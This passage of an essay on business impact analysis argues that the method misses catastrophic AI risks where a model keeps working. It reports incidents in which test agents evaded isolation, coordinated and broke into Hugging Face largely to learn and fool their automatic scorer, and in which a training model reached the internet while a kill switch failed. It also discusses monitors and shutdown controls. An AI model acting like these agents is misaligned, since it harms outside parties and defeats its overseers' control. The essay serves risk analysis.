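Finally, the example treats all serious attempts as equally harmful. Management might tolerate ten attempts to write malware but not one attempt to make a pathogen, so it could set separate limits for different kinds of misuse. If it tolerated no unscreened attempts of the worst kind, the service would have to stop as soon as monitoring failed. A 10-hour repair would then cost $20 million, only $2 million more than under the 2-hour limit.

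## What the analysis misses about catastrophic risk

BIA starts from a function that stops or degrades and traces the resulting harm. In many catastrophic scenarios, however, the AI model keeps working, but someone uses it to hurt people, or it pursues aims its developer did not intend. If every function is still running, the analysis has no disruption to start from, so these scenarios never appear in its results. Adding new types of impact would largely answer the objection that BIA covers only financial risk, but it would not solve this problem.

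### Harm from a model that works

The premise about BIA follows from its definition. Even NIST's broader definition covers only damage to the organization's own systems and data, and a model that helps a customer make a weapon damages neither.

The premise about catastrophes is also sound, because a catastrophe does not require an outage. Koessler and Schuett divide catastrophic risks from AI into misuse, accidents and structural risks. For example, terrorists might use a model to create a pathogen, a highly capable model might seek power and take control from people, or competition might lead companies to cut corners on safety.

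*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates models that fail at something people want from models that succeed at something people do not want. It puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the second category. Its pathway for these weapons begins with a model that has the relevant capabilities, continues with the release of a dangerous agent, and ends in mass injury and death. The model could remain available to every customer throughout. If the attacker were a paying customer of the invented AI company, the attack would slightly increase the company's revenue.

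The objection applies to many scenarios but not all, because some catastrophes could begin with a model failing at a task people want it to do, such as running part of an electricity grid.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, published an outside account of the agents' actions, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

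OpenAI had given the agents difficult cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Roughly 700 took part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task but joined anyway.

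Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models it hosts. This was far from a catastrophe, but it shows how a working model can cause harm outside the company that developed it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the events did not affect its customers' data or its products' functionality or availability. A BIA of those products would therefore have recorded no impact.

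One function did stop. By 4 July, heavy activity by agents had overloaded and taken down an internal tool that supplied them with software. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed one route the agents had used, and rebuilt the tool. OpenAI then restarted the evaluations, and the agents began the attack on Hugging Face within days. The outage was a side effect of the agents' behaviour and not the start of the harm.

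OpenAI could have learned from a BIA how long its evaluations could wait for the tool, but not why the tool had failed, because the method does not examine causes. In this case the cause of the failure was the danger, and restoring the tool allowed the work that led to the intrusion to resume.

For METR's investigation, two of its staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they did not check OpenAI's report. These limits make the counts of agents and messages and the conclusions about motive less certain, but they affect the point about BIA much less, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself.

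### Safeguards that fail

A defender of BIA could reply that a developer should list its safeguards as functions, as the previous section proposed. Losing a safeguard would then count as a disruption, even if the model kept working.

This reply works well for an incident on 20 September 2026, when an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking 3 minutes later, but the company took 2.5 hours to stop the job. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. In a BIA that listed the ability to halt a model, staff would have considered in advance what could happen during those hours and whether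 the company needed a second way to stop the job.

OpenAI has since built a central system for halting research work. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself goes down. Losing this safeguard therefore causes a research outage, a kind of loss that BIA handles well.

The reply works less well for the July intrusion. OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour, but it was not running on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The evaluations had never had this monitoring, and OpenAI had not expected it there, so its absence was not a disruption.

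The agents' isolation is a harder case because OpenAI did expect it to work, so its failure fits the definition of a disruption. But a BIA would have estimated the harm from losing isolation without showing that hundreds of agents might defeat it together. It also could not have detected the attack. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alert that led to the discovery on 19 July, eight days after the attack began.

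A safeguard can also miss something while working as well as its developer expects. If monitoring catches 99 of every 100 attempts at serious misuse, one gets through even though nothing has been disrupted. Listing more functions in the analysis will not help, because the developer needs to know whether 99 per cent is good enough.

### Outages that harm society

Another reply is that an outage could itself be catastrophic if society depended heavily enough on AI. Hospitals, banks and electricity companies might all use the same model and have no staff left who could do the work without it. BIA would suit this scenario, because the harm would begin with an interruption and grow with time.

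*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for dealing with models that prove dangerous after release, warns that shutting down a model could break the applications built on it and, in certain industries, lead to loss of life or significant economic harm. The paper presents this as a possibility, not a measured effect. The outages of September 2026 lasted less than four hours, so they provide little evidence of what would happen if several models were unavailable for a week.

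A developer would struggle to estimate that harm on its own, because it sees requests and payments but not what depends on those requests. The invented company might know the ambulance dispatch service only as a medium-sized account. If the service bought access through another software company, the developer might not even know its name. A questionnaire could find some of these customers, but each would answer only for itself. A hospital that plans to send patients to its neighbour during an outage will report that it can cope, and so will the neighbour, even if both use the same model and would lose it at the same time.

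A regulator that collected plans from many organizations could find such conflicts and see whether customers of several developers relied on the same fallback. This would make BIA more useful for studying society's dependence on AI, but the regulator would then do the most important part of the analysis instead of the developer.

### Harm that nobody can reverse

BIA also assumes that recovery is possible. A company can set a recovery time objective for a login system that it can restore, but the objective is meaningless for human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, because nobody could reverse either.

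Business impact analysis cannot set a workable recovery target for an event that is unacceptable and irreversible from the moment it happens. The recovery time objective has to be shorter than the maximum tolerable period of disruption, which in this case is zero. The only conclusion left is that the company must prevent the event, and that was already known before the analysis.

Other approaches to AI risk directly consider whether harm can be reversed. Chin notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse as one of the characteristics that help identify systemic risks. A BIA can record whether harm is reversible, but its main results are times for resuming work.

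BIA's time limits may be more useful if they measure how long a company has to prevent an irreversible event. In late May 2026, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and gaining internet access that its task did not allow. The intrusion into Hugging Face came about six weeks later. An analyst could ask how much time a company would have between such a warning and serious harm, and so how quickly it must respond.

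### Ranking risks without likelihoods

Because BIA leaves out likelihood, a developer cannot tell from it which catastrophic risk deserves the most attention or whether any of them is acceptable. Suppose a developer compares an outage that would kill 10 people with a misuse scenario that would kill 1 million. Ranking them by consequence puts misuse far ahead. But if the outage has a one-in-ten chance of happening in a year, its expected toll is one death a year. The misuse scenario's expected toll would be higher, at 100 deaths a year, if its annual probability were one in 10,000, but lower, at 0.1, if its probability were one in 10 million.

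It may be impossible to tell which of those probabilities is closer to the truth. No company has a long record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and experts could disagree by a factor of 1,000. A method that needs no probabilities therefore has some appeal. The company can find out what would happen if monitoring failed during an attack, and prepare for it, without knowing how likely the attack is.

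An estimate of consequences alone helps with preparation more than with the decision to release a model. Management must decide whether the remaining risk is low enough, and if it considered only consequences, it would reject almost everything, since someone can usually imagine a disastrous outcome. Management need not base the decision on expected deaths. It could refuse any avoidable chance of extinction, however small, but it would still need some idea of which choices created such a chance.

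### Events outside anyone's experience

The people who fill in a BIA questionnaire usually know their own work well. A payroll manager, for example, has seen a late payroll and can describe the complaints. But there is no precedent for an AI system permanently taking control from people, so answers about that would be speculation, and analysts would have no earlier recovery to check them against.

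Even the much smaller events of July were new to the people who handled them. Hugging Face described the intrusion as unlike anything it had dealt with before, because an autonomous system of AI agents had carried it out from start to finish. At OpenAI, the leaders who responded to the internal tool's outage did not know about the message board or the significance of the agents' communication, although another team had seen signs in May. A workshop with these teams might have helped, but only if someone had asked about strange behaviour as well as lost services.

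Methods that rely on experts imagining the future have a similar problem, since the experts have not seen a catastrophe either. The problem is worse in BIA, where the people who run each activity are asked about interruptions to that activity. Developers do gain experience as incidents occur, and one that ran a workshop today could use the July intrusion as a case, though the next incident may not resemble it.

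### Halting as a loss

BIA counts time without a service as harm, so a deliberate halt looks much like a fault. This can be the wrong way to judge the shutdown of a dangerous model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that nuclear power stations and financial markets use emergency shutdowns to stop a failure from becoming a catastrophe. They recommend that AI developers build the capacity to restrict or withdraw a model quickly.

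OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Under such a rule, the company would have to justify continuing, whereas a BIA is used to determine how soon an activity should resume, on the assumption that it should.

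A defender of BIA can answer that management can use the same figures to estimate what a pause would cost. Knowing the cost in advance, it can set money aside, warn customers and decide who may order the pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes OpenAI as expecting to "hit pause" again as AI develops, so developers can plan for pauses.

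OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a model gained internet access. During the pause, the company investigated the cause and added blocks in two independent layers, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, sets out the safeguards it now uses from training to release. The pause applied to research, not customer products, so a BIA confined to those products would have missed its cost. OpenAI said its response to the July intrusion, which included an earlier pause in training, had brought "significant cost and delays to frontier research". It moved some staff to security and safety work during that earlier pause, and a BIA could help a company plan such moves in advance.

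For the invented company, knowing the cost of a halt might help management decide when to stop the service. A 3-hour halt would cost $3 million in revenue, with no contract credits, and would end just as the ambulance callers began to be in danger. Suppose an alert suggests an attack that would do $3 billion of harm, and that halting would prevent all of it. Halting is then worth the cost if the chance that the alert is real exceeds one in 1,000. Management could agree on this threshold in advance, so that responders would not have to argue about revenue during an attack.

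Only the $3 million comes from a financial BIA. The estimates of the harm and its probability must come from elsewhere, and a company that had only the $3 million figure might hesitate to stop. O'Brien and colleagues note that developers already stand to lose money and reputation from a shutdown, and may fear falling behind less cautious competitors. An exact list of those losses could make developers more reluctant to shut down. The researchers suggest that regulation, industry standards or financial incentives may be necessary to offset these disincentives.

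A company can also set time limits that favour halting. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Unlike a recovery time objective, which limits how long work may stay stopped, this rule limits how long suspicious work may continue. It is needed alongside the 35-second limit for Control Room, which begins only after someone decides to intervene and so does not limit how long that decision takes.

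A BIA can help plan what staff and customers do during a safety pause, but evidence of safety should determine when the pause ends. If a company gave the pause a recovery time objective of 5 days, staff might feel pressure to resume on the fifth day whether or not they had fixed the problem. Condon reports that OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

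O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to define fallback options in advance for customers who depend on a model that might be withdrawn, and to use partial restrictions where these are enough. In one of their hypothetical cases, a developer limits how many prompts customers can send each hour, but exempts approved customers in safety-critical work, such as emergency services. An emergency dispatch service could keep running under such an exemption. A BIA could help the developer decide which customers to approve and how quickly the others would need an alternative.

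Exemptions work when the danger comes from a few malicious users, but if the model is dangerous even in the hands of a trusted customer, the developer must withdraw it from everyone. The dispatch service would then need a different model or enough people to answer the calls. The framework also depends on the developer controlling access, so it is of little use once people have downloaded a model and can run it themselves.

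### What other techniques supply

Koessler and Schuett advise companies to use several risk assessment techniques together. Three of the ten they selected cover much of what BIA leaves out.

Scenario analysis develops possible futures and looks for the risks in each one. A group could start with a scenario in which agents cooperate against their instructions, without naming a function that has failed.

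A bow tie diagram shows the causes of an unwanted event on one side and its consequences on the other, along with the controls that could prevent the event or reduce the damage. Analysts drawing one for the event "test agents reach the internet" could notice that nobody was monitoring the evaluations.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) works backwards from an unwanted event to the ways a system's controls might not have the desired effect. Chin recommends it for risks that arise from complex interactions, where small failures can combine into a catastrophe even though each part seems to work as intended.
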